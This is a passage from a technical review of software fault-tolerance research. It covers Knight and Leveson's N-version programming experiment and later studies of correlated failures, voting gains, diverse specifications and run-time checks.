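Another mistake concerned three points in a straight line. The angle at one of these points is 180 degrees when the point lies between the other two, and zero when it lies at one end. More than one student handled only one of these cases. This fault made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, because it interacted differently with the rest of each program. The first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

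Knight and Leveson attributed the first mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the second to a poor grasp of geometry. Neither came from an ambiguity in the requirement. In a questionnaire, the students had named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest.

The acceptance test also missed ordinary slips. One student typed y[i] where y[j] belonged, and the program failed 1,297 times in a million. In another version, one path through a function never set the function's result, so the program used whatever value was in memory and failed 607 times. These faults look like the random, unrelated mistakes that N-version programming is good at outvoting. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch most such slips, so common misconceptions would make up a larger share of the remaining faults.

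### Different faults, same inputs

Identical mistakes cannot explain all of the coincident failures. Five or more versions failed together on 119 inputs, but no set of similar faults spans more than four versions, so at least two different mistakes must have caused the failures on each of those inputs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced each version's failures to the faults that caused them. Some students had made equivalent logical errors. Other errors looked quite different, but the versions containing them still failed together more often than chance would predict. The researchers attributed this to certain special-case inputs that are hard to handle in several parts of the solution.

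Two programs can fail on the same input even when a reviewer comparing their code would find no mistake in common. Points in a straight line again provide an example. Suppose two programs must decide whether three points fit inside a circle. One starts by looking for the two points that are furthest apart, and picks the wrong two when all three are in line. The other skips that step and computes the radius from a formula that divides by the area of the triangle, which is zero when the points are in line.

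Knight and Leveson later wrote that such cases had puzzled them, since some of the faults were in entirely unrelated parts of the programs. They realised that correlated failures depend on the function each program computes along the path it takes for a given input, rather than on which line is wrong. This is a serious problem for attempts to establish independence by inspecting program texts for shared mistakes.

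Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, mapped some of the failing inputs with Paul Ammann. They held all but two input values fixed, varied those two over a fine grid, and marked the grid points where a program gave a wrong output. The marks formed solid patches rather than isolated points. The patches varied hugely in size. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and a grid spacing of 0.2 was enough to chart one patch, while another needed 0.000001. Two versions fail together where their patches overlap. If many programs have patches around awkward cases such as straight lines, overlaps are common even when the faults and patch sizes differ.

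Part of the dependence may also be specific to the launch interceptor problem, which is prone to the error masking that Bishop found in reactor software. Each of the 15 conditions holds if at least one set of points meets it, so the program in effect joins many small tests with "or". A list of 100 points has 98 sets of three consecutive points, and one set that clearly exceeds the limit hides any mistakes about the others. Bishop estimates that masking could make coincident failures in this problem 10 to 100 times as common as under independence, and thinks the problem may be close to a worst case.

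The average pair of versions failed together 36 times as often as it would if failures were independent. This is within Bishop's range, so masking could account for much of the average. Masking is a less convincing explanation for versions 8 and 20, which failed together about 1,000 times as often as they would if failures were independent.

### The objections of Avizienis and his former students

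Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had proposed N-version programming with Chen, rejected the experiment as a test of his method. So did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. By 1990 the argument had become so bitter that Knight and Leveson responded publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quoting their critics and addressing the objections in turn.

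Avizienis complained of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson had imposed no particular development method, and each student worked alone as part of a course. In a later UCLA experiment, pairs of students were paid to work full time for 12 weeks. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's published method, in which N people or teams write N versions separately. Their versions also had lower failure rates than any the UCLA group had published. In Kelly's experiment, for example, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, though Kelly may have chosen those inputs to be difficult.

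All of these experiments used students, so the critics' own results had the same weakness. Professionals would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would not necessarily share fewer. Knight and Leveson thought it reasonable to suppose that students' errors are more random than professionals'. One of their Irvine participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's program had failures that correlated with those in the program of a Virginia student who had none. This is a single case, and the experiment did not systematically compare professionals with students.

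Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 inputs unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were inadequate for such software, but said Joseph had misunderstood the test. The students had already tested their own programs, and the acceptance test only ensured that the programs were fit for the experiment. Few failed it. More testing would have removed more faults, but not necessarily the shared ones. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had studied eight versions of another program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults that caused correlated failures. One possible reason is that people who design tests overlook the same special cases as people who write programs.

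Knight and Leveson disagreed with Joseph about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote among three versions as a failure whenever two of them failed. Joseph objected that the system gives a wrong output only if the failing versions make similar errors, since otherwise the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no output is also a failure, because otherwise a program that stopped on every run would count as perfectly reliable.

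Each side is right about some systems. A railway signal can turn red when its programs disagree, but a flight controller has to keep flying the aircraft. This distinction makes little difference to the experiment's findings, however. A colleague of Knight and Leveson repeated the votes separately for each of the 241 results, and the outcome was the same. Each result is either true or false, so two versions that are both wrong about it must agree. Versions that failed together must therefore have been wrong mostly about the same results.

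Avizienis and Lyu also thought the problem was too small to leave room for diversity. They said its requirement was 6 pages long, compared with 64 in the UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that both experiments were tiny by industrial standards, where even a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more. The UCLA document was longer because it specified algorithms and intermediate results that the voter could compare, which left the programmers fewer ways to differ. The UCLA team itself had concluded that part of its document was overspecified.

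That experiment was the critics' main evidence that a disciplined process gives different results. Among 82 faults removed before acceptance, the UCLA team found only one identical pair. But the team had counted faults, and independence concerns failures. Among Knight and Leveson's own programs, version 22 had fewer faults than version 26 (three compared with seven) but failed more often (9,656 times compared with 883). Different faults can also cause coincident failures, so finding few identical pairs does not establish independence. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also pointed to programs from a NASA project, developed by a method close to UCLA's, whose failures were not independent either.

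Avizienis had based his method on the conjecture that separate programming gives "a low probability" of similar errors in several versions. Knight and Leveson observed that no experiment can refute this claim unless someone specifies how low the probability is. The claim that versions fail independently is precise enough to test, and some engineers were relying on it.

Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because he thought nobody could repeat the procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published the procedure and the complete requirement. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used that requirement in 2026 to repeat the study with AI-written programs. The Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) discusses the comparison between the two studies.

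Knight and Leveson had much the stronger argument on the statistical question. Their critics offered no evidence that the failures were independent. The critics reasonably argued that a stricter process might reduce the number of shared faults, and one experiment with one process could not settle that. Brilliant and colleagues later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to prevent those that cause correlated failures, which gives some reason to doubt that a stricter process would help.

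### How much voting helped

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the failures were not independent for this problem, so calculations that assume independence may overstate the reliability of an N-version system. They said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Their versions were small, and many faults in large systems arise at the interfaces between components. They advised against N-version programming in crucial systems until more evidence was available. The wording they quoted in 1990 limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis had assumed independence.

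Popular accounts often go further. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) says Knight and Leveson "famously debunked" the assumption of independent failures. That is fair, but people can easily stretch it into the claim that they debunked N-version programming itself. The article accepts that the method improves reliability somewhat, but argues that the improvement is too small to justify the cost. *Probably not*, a University of Washington course slide, describes the benefit as "additive" but not "multiplicative".

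In their reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions with voting, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been about 0.0000015, an improvement of nearly 480-fold. Voting was worthwhile, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a system more than 25 times as reliable as the real one.

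A 1-out-of-2 system would have improved reliability more. The average pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million, about 54 times less often than a single version failed. If the versions had failed independently, the pair would have failed about 1,900 times less often than a single version.

These are averages over every possible choice of versions, and one bad program affects them considerably. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, recomputed the gain for three versions without rounding and got a factor of 19. When they left out version 22, it fell to 11. At least 8,401 of that version's 9,656 failures occurred when every other version was right, and a voter corrects such failures. Removing version 22 therefore halved the average failure rate of a single version but improved the three-version rate by only about 14%. Much of the 19-fold gain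 came from protection against picking the worst program.

The experiment was not designed to show whether the gain from voting justifies paying for three programs. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that it does, because a developer who spends the same money on one excellent version is unlikely to make it that many times better than an ordinary one. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on Knight and Leveson's data by removing the worst versions one at a time. The gain first fell, to a factor of 7 with four versions removed, and then rose unevenly, reaching 92 with fifteen removed. At that point only 12 versions remained, and the factor of 92 depends on about four of the million inputs. In the NASA programs, by contrast, the gains were smaller where the versions were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody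 could predict which trend a new project would follow.

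## Later experiments and field records with human-written programs

### Twenty navigation programs for NASA

In 1985, NASA's Langley Research Center began an experiment with a larger problem and stricter testing than Knight and Leveson's, which critics faulted on both points. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes the experiment's 20 versions, which 60 programmers from four universities developed and certified.

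The programs estimate a vehicle's acceleration from the readings of eight accelerometers on the four sloping faces of a navigation instrument. They must do this even after some of the sensors have failed, so they have to work out which readings to ignore. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, who later set the same problem again, describe the process in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005). Each team of two graduate students had ten weeks to write a Pascal program, which then went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests. After these tests, the original researchers ran all 20 programs on more than 900,000 inputs.

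Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, list how many versions failed on each of the 920,746 inputs. At least one version failed on 75,478 of them, and at least two failed on 21,545. By these counts, a single version failed on 0.53% of inputs on average, and a vote among three versions failed on 0.041% of inputs, averaged over all 1,140 possible trios. Voting therefore made failures about 13 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, it would have made them more than 100 times rarer.

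Two programs, one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and one from the University of Illinois, produced about 97% of all the failures. They failed together on at least 20,000 inputs, while about 2,400 would have been expected if their failures were independent. The 18 trios that contain both programs, out of 1,140, account for more than four-fifths of the average failure rate with voting. In each of these 18, the vote was wrong on more than 2% of inputs, about four times as often as the average single version failed. Bishop reports that between 60% and 80% of trios, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure.

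The gain from voting also varied greatly between universities. Each of the first four rows below covers the possible trios of one university's five versions.

| Versions from | One version fails | Vote of three fails | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina State | 0.00003 | never in the test | – |
| Virginia | 0.0001 | 0.000034 | 3 |
| Illinois | 0.0092 | 0.000027 | 335 |
| UCLA | 0.012 | 0.00019 | 62 |
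| All four | 0.0053 | 0.00041 | 13 |

Three-program systems from Virginia and Illinois were almost equally reliable, but the gain from voting was about a hundred times larger at Illinois because only Illinois had a very bad program for the other two to outvote. A large gain may therefore reflect a bad program in the system more than high final reliability.

Mixing the universities made matters worse here because it put the two bad programs in the same trio. Apart from that pair, versions from different universities failed together about as often as versions from the same university. Walker and Caglayan also concluded that separate sites did little to prevent shared mistakes.

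One shared mistake concerned the search for a bad sensor. The programs compare each face of the instrument with the other three, which makes six comparisons. A bad sensor normally causes a discrepancy in the three comparisons that involve its face, but noise can cause one in a fourth. Five teams at three universities mishandled that case. Some of their programs reported that the whole system had failed, and another did not search for the bad sensor. The teams made much the same mistake, but it affected different numbers of inputs in different programs. One program had trouble in only 3 of the 15 possible combinations.

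Walker and Caglayan list 14 pairs of versions whose correlated failures they attribute to related mistakes, and 17 more pairs that failed together because of unrelated mistakes. The teams that wrote the two worst programs both forgot to mark the best estimate of acceleration as undefined after a system failure, yet this shared fault never made both programs fail on the same input. Most of their 20,000 joint failures must have involved a different fault in the UCLA program, a variable with the wrong starting value.

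Bishop gives another reason why different faults in these programs caused coincident failures. A fault in the sensor diagnosis tends to show up when a sensor's status changes, because the program then uses too many or too few sensors. Two programs with different diagnostic faults can therefore both fail at that moment.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which evidently concerns the same 20 programs, reports that system testing uncovered 61 distinct faults, fewer than 12% of which showed any positive correlation. Seven similar faults affected as many as 14 versions, though most of the faults were trivial and proper testing would have caught them easily. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the requirement had caused both.

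### Six languages at UCLA

At UCLA, Avizienis, Lyu and Schutz had six two-person teams write flight control software for landing an aircraft automatically, each in a different programming language. Bishop counts 93 faults in the whole project, only two of them common to more than one version. The causes of these two were an illegible part of the document and a failure to act on a change to the requirement.

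An example shows why Knight and Leveson did not accept this rarity of identical faults as evidence of independence. Suppose two programs each contain ten faults, one of which is common to both. The common fault causes a failure on one input in a thousand, and each of the others on one input in a million. Although 90% of each program's faults are its own, when one program fails, the other also fails about 99% of the time.

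The opposite can also happen, as with the forgotten "undefined" mark in the NASA programs. Only failure rates could settle the matter, and Knight and Leveson found none in the UCLA publications. The simulated use covered only 1,000 inputs. Even if the inputs had been random and no two versions had failed together, the test could have shown with 95% confidence only that a pair fails together on fewer than about 3 inputs in 1,000.

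Identical faults made up a larger share of the faults that survived acceptance testing. The 82 faults removed earlier included only one identical pair. Later testing uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical, and code inspection then found six others, all different. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the idea that testing removes individual slips more readily than shared misconceptions.

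Bishop's review of several experiments found fewer faults in programs written in strongly typed languages, such as Ada and Modula-2, than in programs written in assembler. The choice of language had little effect on how many faults the versions shared.

Lyu and He revised the UCLA process for a later flight control experiment with Rockwell. Teams asked an average of 11 questions about the requirement, compared with 150 in the NASA project. After the first acceptance test, 7 of the 12 versions had no known faults, and an average trio was about 13 times as reliable as a single version. After the second, 11 had no known faults, so no trio could contain two programs with known faults. Better development and testing can evidently prevent coincident failures by reducing the number of faulty programs, whether or not the remaining faults are independent.

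### The NASA problem again, 17 years later

In 2002 researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong gave the NASA problem to 34 teams of four undergraduates. The teams wrote in C, had twelve weeks, and worked from a corrected version of the requirement. To be accepted, each program had to pass about 1,200 tests, essentially the same ones NASA had used for certification.

In a run of 100,000 further inputs, 30 of the 34 programs never failed. The other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. The average failure rate across all 34 was 0.14%, roughly a quarter of the NASA figure. Only two pairs of programs failed together, on 57 inputs in all, and no three programs failed on the same input.

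If the programs had failed independently, about 63 coincident failures would have been expected, so the total appears to support independence, but the individual pairs fit that assumption less closely.

| Versions | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed mostly on inputs where a sensor broke down during operation. The calculation can be repeated from the published counts for each group of inputs, sorted by how many sensors had failed and when. The expected joint failures then add up to about 24, compared with 25 observed. Given the state of the sensors, the two versions therefore failed nearly independently. They failed together three times as often as independence across all inputs would predict because the same sensor states were hard for both, much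 as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Version 34 took part in every coincident failure. It was a poor program in which the programmers had hard-coded some intermediate results to suit particular test inputs. Without it, no two programs would have failed together. But only four programs were imperfect, so adding or removing one can change the conclusion completely.

Cai and colleagues overestimated the gain from three versions, at about 15,000-fold, because they divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios, as though each pair of programs belonged to only one trio. Each pair belongs to 32 trios, so the gain is about 460-fold. The same error affects their second estimate, of 900- to 20,000-fold, because they assumed that a vote of three is 11 times as reliable as a 1-out-of-2 pair. When no three versions ever fail together, a vote of three fails about three times as often as such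 a pair, so their estimates for pairs imply a gain of roughly 30- to 700-fold for three versions.

Their comparison with the NASA programs also needs correcting. They give the average NASA version a failure rate of 0.069, 13 times the rate in Walker and Caglayan's counts. They estimate that voting made the NASA programs 80 to 330 times as reliable, but using the lower rate reduces that to between 6 and 25 times.

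The Hong Kong programs were still clearly better, and far fewer of them failed together. Cai and colleagues credit the stable requirement, a better-controlled process and improvements in how universities teach programming. Since all of these changed at once, along with the language and team size, the experiment cannot show which changes mattered.

Different teams still made the same mistakes. Eleven of the 20 NASA teams and 4 of the 34 Hong Kong teams forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits. Thirteen Hong Kong teams set the display mode incorrectly, although the display was one of the easiest parts and the requirement described it clearly. The acceptance tests exposed these faults before the final run, so the low count of coincident failures partly reflects how well the tests covered the mistakes that people tend to share.

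### Thousands of small programs

An experiment with a few dozen versions of one program gives little evidence about other programs. Van der Meulen's large collection of programs submitted to a website let him calculate, for many problems, how often two programs chosen at random from a pool fail together, and how that rate changes with the pool's average reliability.

Among unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. Among reliable ones, pairing made undetected failures about 100 times rarer on average, which is a large improvement but much less than independence would give. If programs that each fail on one input in 100,000 failed independently, pairing them would make undetected failures 100,000 times rarer.

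The result for unreliable programs is partly due to arithmetic, because two programs cannot fail together more often than either fails alone. Two programs that each fail on half of inputs would fail together on a quarter of inputs if their failures were independent, and on half at most, which is only twice the independent rate. For programs that each fail on one input in 100,000, the joint failure rate could be as much as 100,000 times the independent rate. Near-independence among unreliable programs is therefore no reason to expect it among reliable ones.

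Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) gave a further gain, but not a very large one. This fits the earlier experiments and is unsurprising, since a programmer who overlooks a special case in C would probably overlook it in Pascal too.

Van der Meulen lists several drawbacks of the data: the programs are small, the programmers were self-selected, and many debugged in an unusual way, by resubmitting until the website accepted their answer. But the collection covers many problems, so his main result is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them, which is a concern with both the launch interceptor and the navigation programs.

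### Three versions or one good one

A 13-fold or even a 100-fold gain may still be poor value if the same money could buy one much better program. At the time of the debate, Boeing had chosen a single high-quality version for its 777, while Airbus relied at least partly on several. Hatton, who favoured several versions, expected the gain from voting to grow as versions improved, though more slowly than if they failed independently, which would make voting most attractive for the most demanding systems.

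The NASA programs gave Littlewood and colleagues their main evidence against this expectation. They calculated the gain separately for six sensor states.

| Sensors failed beforehand | Sensor fails during operation | One version fails | Vote of three fails | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 0.029 | 0.0024 | 12 |
| 1 | yes | 0.0064 | 0.0001 | 64 |
| 0 | yes | 0.00047 | 0.00014 | 3.4 |
| 2 | no | 0.000083 | 0.000017 | 4.9 |
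| 0 | no | 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4.3 |
| 1 | no | 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2.1 |

Voting helped less when the versions were more reliable. In an earlier simulation, Djambazov and Popov had also found that dependence between versions increases as they become more reliable.

This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because all six rows describe the same 20 programs in different circumstances, not programs that were developed better or worse. The large gains in the first two rows probably come mostly from outvoting the two bad programs. Littlewood and colleagues accept that nobody had collected the data for this purpose. But they only needed to show that the gain can shrink, and the difficulty function makes it easy to see how.

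Suppose a development process produces versions that fail with probability 0.1 on 0.9% of inputs and with probability 0.5 on another 0.02%. One version then fails on 0.001 of all inputs and a 1-out-of-2 pair on 0.00014, a gain of about 7. If better training halves both probabilities, the single rate halves and the joint rate falls to a quarter, so the gain doubles to 14, as Hatton expected. If better testing instead eliminates every failure in the larger group of inputs, the single rate drops to 0.0001 and the joint rate to 0.00005. Both the single version and the pair are more reliable than before, but the gain is only 2. The effect on the gain depends on whether an improvement removes mistakes that few versions make or mistakes that many versions share, and a developer seldom knows this in advance.

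Bishop gives a different argument for using several versions when quality is high. Suppose, pessimistically, that a vote of three is safe only if at least two of the versions have no faults at all. If each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, three are no safer than one. At 90%, the risk with three is between three and four times lower, and at 99% it is over 30 times lower. The calculation assumes that a fault in one version does not make a fault in another more likely, but a mistake in the requirement could make all three faulty at once.

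*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* reports that in 2001 Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton's. Sha found that, for a fixed budget, one well-made version was almost always better than three, even if the three had uncorrelated faults. Such results depend heavily on how quickly extra effort improves a single program. Knight and Leveson pointed out in 1990 that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with other uses of the same money, such as more sophisticated testing or formal verification.

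Walker and Caglayan compared voting with recovery blocks, in which the system runs one program, checks its output, and runs the next program if the check rejects it. Using the failure counts from the NASA experiment, they calculated that a three-version recovery block beats a three-version vote if the check catches at least 80.5% of wrong outputs. With many versions, voting becomes the better choice. The calculation assumes that the check never rejects a correct output and that its misses are independent of the programs' failures. The programs' own failures had just proved not to be independent of each other, and the threshold would be higher if the check tended to fail on the same inputs as the programs.

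### What records from real use contain

Experiments with students do not show whether professional products share faults in the same way. Gashi, Popov and Strigini studied bug reports for four commercial and open-source database servers. They took the commands that triggered a reported bug in one server and ran them on the others. Very few of the bugs made a second server fail, and none affected more than two. Only four would have caused two servers to fail identically, in which case comparing the servers' answers would not have revealed the problem.

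Such a collection includes only bugs that somebody noticed and reported. Users almost always notice a crash, but they may accept a total that is slightly wrong, particularly if a second database gives the same total. The four undetectable cases are therefore a minimum. Bug reports also don't record how often ordinary use triggers each bug, so we can't calculate a joint failure rate from the number of shared bugs.

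The records for aircraft and railways have the same gap, and it is probably wider. In the Airbus flight controls that Bishop describes, such as those on the A310, two computers with different software shut down if they disagree too much, and another pair takes over. In Ericsson's railway signalling system, diverse programs work with on/off values, which makes disagreements easy to recognise.

A log of shutdowns or disagreements can show that one program detected a failure in another. It does not record errors that both programs share, so the number of disagreements does not indicate the number of shared failures. A shared error is discovered only if it has visible consequences and someone traces them to the software.

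Littlewood and colleagues cite some failure rates for systems in service. In one set of control and monitoring systems, potentially safety-related functions failed about four times in 100 million hours. Another analysis used US Federal Aviation Administration records of systems whose failures had led the agency to issue an airworthiness directive. It tentatively put the failure rate of some aircraft software at between one in a million hours and one in 100 million hours, but the analyst stressed that trustworthy data were hard to obtain. These figures do not separate diverse systems from single programs, so they cannot show how much the second version contributed.

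The limit that Butler and Finelli found for testing also applies to service records. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 3 million hours. A year with no failures shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one per million hours, which is a thousand times the usual maximum for catastrophic failures.

### Counting faults and counting failures

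In both the experiments and the field records, most faults occur in only one version. This was true of the NASA and UCLA programs and the database servers, and it is why a second program catches so much. The results seem to differ on how much protection is left once these easy cases are excluded. The database reports suggest that a second server would catch nearly everything, whereas voting made the NASA programs only about 13 times as reliable.

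The sources disagree partly because they count different things. If users had reported the faults in the NASA programs as bugs, that list would also have looked reassuring, because only seven of the 61 faults were similar. It would not have shown that two programs with largely different faults could make a vote go wrong on 2% of inputs.

The database servers may also really have less in common. Different organisations developed them over many years, not from a single requirements document within one term, and heavy use had already exposed many of their faults. Deciding between these explanations would require running the servers side by side on a realistic workload and counting how often they fail together, with a trusted source of correct answers for cases where they agree.

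## Experiments in which people wrote specifications and checks separately

In each of the Knight–Leveson and NASA experiments, all the programmers worked from the same requirement, so a gap or mistake in it could end up in every version. In the 1980s several groups tried to write more than one version of the formal specification as well as of the program. Another group kept finished programs and had new people write checks for them.

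### Two specifications compared before coding

*Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software* (Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues, 1981) describes a pilot project with features typical of nuclear plant protection. Developers working independently wrote two specifications in a formal language. The team checked them against the requirement and for internal consistency, then compared them by symbolic execution. This technique runs a specification on symbols instead of particular numbers, so each result is a formula that covers many inputs.

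For the shop's discount, one author might write "age > 65" and the other "age ≥ 65". The formulas differ only at 65, and symbolic execution finds this immediately. Random testing would find it too, since one customer in 50 is 65, but it could easily miss a rarer special case. Knight and Leveson report that the comparison detected specification faults, which the team repaired before anyone produced the programs.

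If both authors misread the requirement in the same way, their formulas match. The check against the requirement might still catch the mistake, but only if the checker reads the requirement differently. Once the disagreements between the two specifications are repaired, any error left in one is also in the other and carries over into both programs. Testing was unlikely to reveal such an error, because the project counted an output as correct whenever the two programs agreed.

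When the two authors disagree, somebody still has to find out who is right. Suppose that one reader in ten misreads "over 65" and that the two authors read it independently. In 100 pairs, 18 disagree and one shares the misreading. If the developers settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, nine of the 18 end up with the wrong rule. With the shared misreading, that makes ten wrong rules, the same number as with a single author. If the developers instead ask the shop about each disagreement, only the shared misreading remains, so the whole improvement comes from asking.

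Bishop doubted that diverse specifications were worth using routinely, partly because they might not be equivalent. He expected developers to use one good specification method unless they could prove that the different specifications matched. Ramamoorthy's team was attempting roughly that kind of proof.

### Three languages and one author

Kelly and Avizienis gave programmers at UCLA an airport scheduling problem with specifications in OBJ (a formal language), PDL (a notation for program designs) and English. The programmers wrote 18 programs, in which Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults.

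One person had written all three specifications, which is why Knight and Leveson called their independence merely syntactic. For example, an author who mistakenly believes that customers aged 65 qualify for a discount will write that in OBJ, in PDL and in English. Every programmer could then follow the specification perfectly and still produce a program that gives the wrong result for those customers. The experiment could show whether the notation affects readers' mistakes, but not whether a second author would have caught the first one's misunderstandings.

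A formal notation can help a single author. Bishop concludes from the experiments with diverse specifications that fairly formal notations reduced the faults caused by incompleteness and ambiguity. An author writing in English can put "over 65" without thinking about customers of exactly 65, but in a formal language the author has to choose between ">" and "≥". If the author chooses wrongly, programmers who might have queried the English phrase have no reason to query the precise rule.

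The programs were unreliable, each handling between 35% and 95% of 100 inputs correctly. Knight and Leveson list an average failure rate of 0.27 for one program and 0.20 for three with voting. Nobody tested whether the failures were independent. If three programs each failed independently on 27% of inputs, the vote would fail on 3 × 0.27² − 2 × 0.27³ = 0.18 of them. The observed 0.20 is close to that, but as with van der Meulen's unreliable programs, this is little evidence of independence, because the rate would have been only 0.27 if all three programs had always failed together.

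### Three reactor programs in PODS

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) used professionals. The British Safety and Reliability Directorate acted as the customer and wrote the requirement for a system that shuts down a reactor when its power rises too high (Simcox 1988, in *Software Fault Tolerance*). Three organisations each built a version.

| Team | Specification | Programming language |
|---|---|---|
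| Central Electricity Research Laboratory, England | informal | Fortran |
| Technical Research Centre of Finland | X-SPEC, a formal language | Fortran |
| Halden Reactor Project, Norway | X-SPEC | assembly language |

After all three versions had passed the same acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on about 600,000 inputs, investigated every disagreement, and found only seven faults. Simcox traces six to ambiguities or errors in the requirement and one to the formal specification. Bishop, who led the write-up of the project, attributes all seven to omissions and ambiguities in the requirement. The programmers were experienced and quality control was good, and on either account no original fault came from coding, although the programmers introduced two new faults while making corrections.

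Five of the seven faults occurred in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the requirement differently. The other two occurred in both the Norwegian and the Finnish versions and were detected because the English version's output differed. If the customer had bought only the Norwegian and Finnish versions, both faults would have gone unnoticed. A misreading shared by all three teams would have caused no disagreement, so there were at least seven faults.

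The two shared faults are weak evidence against X-SPEC because there are so few of them, even though the Norwegian and Finnish teams both used it and programmed in different languages. A follow-up study also found shared faults in early versions of the English and Finnish programs, although those teams had specified the system differently. The researchers could switch individual faults in these programs on and off. They had 15 faults in one program and 13 in the other, making 195 pairs. About 80% of the pairs failed independently or nearly so, almost 15% failed together, and about 5% never failed together. Bishop found that most of the pairs that failed together involved shared faults that came from the requirement.

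An earlier reactor experiment, at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, suggests why such faults dominate by the end of a project. By Bishop's figures, 12 of its 104 faults came from the document that all the programmers used. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only two of these 12, so ten of the 18 remaining faults came from that document. One would expect this if the testers worked out the correct outputs from the same document as the programmers.

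The three PODS versions took nearly 2,300 hours to develop, compared with nearly 1,000 for a single version. The extra work caught about five faults in a small program, which may be worth the money for a reactor but for little else.

### Checks written for somebody else's program

A run-time check is a condition that a program evaluates as it runs, such as that a computed distance is not negative. It is usually a weak specification. In 1990, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall published a study of how well people write such checks for programs they did not write.

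Twenty-four students wrote checks for eight of the 27 launch interceptor programs, with three students assigned to each program. They worked independently and had a week. They first wrote checks from the requirement alone. Then they read the program, noted any faults they saw, and added checks that used the code.

Simcox lists the main kinds of check. Many students recomputed a result with a different algorithm, which amounts to writing part of another version. Some worked backwards from the output to the input, as when checking a square root by squaring it. Others tested whether values lay in a sensible range or whether the program used its data structures correctly.

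Together, the students exposed just over half of the 26 known faults. Checks written from the requirement alone accounted for a fifth of the detections, reading the code for two-fifths, and checks written after reading the code for the other two-fifths. So checks written from the requirement alone caught roughly one in ten of the known faults.

That figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on a specification written without seeing the code. But it does not mean that specification writers should read the code first. The students had already worked through the requirement before they opened the programs, so they could compare their own interpretation with what they read. Someone who reads the program first may adopt the interpretation it implements, and the study had no group that did this. The later checks also benefited from the students' practice on the earlier ones.

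Six of the detected faults had gone unnoticed when the programs ran on a million inputs alongside the reference program. A voter compares only outputs, but a check inside a program can examine intermediate values, so it can catch a wrong value that doesn't affect the output.

Simcox reports that at least one member of an average pair of launch interceptor programs failed on 1,384 inputs in a million, and that voting, by comparing the two outputs, revealed about 99% of these failures. The students' figure of "just over half" is not directly comparable, because it counts faults rather than failures that reached the outputs.

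The students varied greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Leveson and her colleagues also found that some promising checks missed an error because they were in the wrong place in the program, and that others reported errors that did not exist. Such false alarms can make a system fail even when its programs are correct. Suppose both programs in a two-program recovery block are perfect, but the check wrongly rejects one correct output in ten, independently each time. It then rejects both outputs, and the system fails, on 1% of inputs.

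Researchers at Newcastle University tried recovery blocks in a larger program, a naval command and control simulator of about 8,000 lines. In three rounds of trials, the system recovered from 68%, 53% and 81% of potential failures. The checks and spare programs added about 60% to the application software. The average time between failures rose from 0.31 to 0.74 hours. This gain was useful but much smaller than the gains from voting in the launch interceptor and navigation experiments. Problems with the recovery machinery explain a little of the difference.

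### Testing, voting and reading

Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, compared five ways of finding faults: run-time checks, voting, testing, reading the code, and automatic analysis of how data flows through it. Extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, as Knight and Leveson had told their critics, so developers cannot count on it to remove the faults that voting misses.

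Testing did help in the Hong Kong experiment on the navigation problem, where acceptance tests exposed two mistakes that several teams had made.

A University of California thesis on the same comparison, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, concludes that voting is no substitute for testing. It also reports that, for most of the faults, only one of the five techniques worked. This pattern can appear when the techniques complement each other, but also when every technique is weak. Suppose each of five techniques finds any given fault with probability 0.2, independently of the others. At least one of them then finds 67% of the faults, and exactly one finds 41%. About six in ten of the detected faults would be found by only one technique, even though no technique was better suited to particular faults. Using several techniques would still help in that case, but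 so might using one of them more thoroughly.

### What a second author can expose

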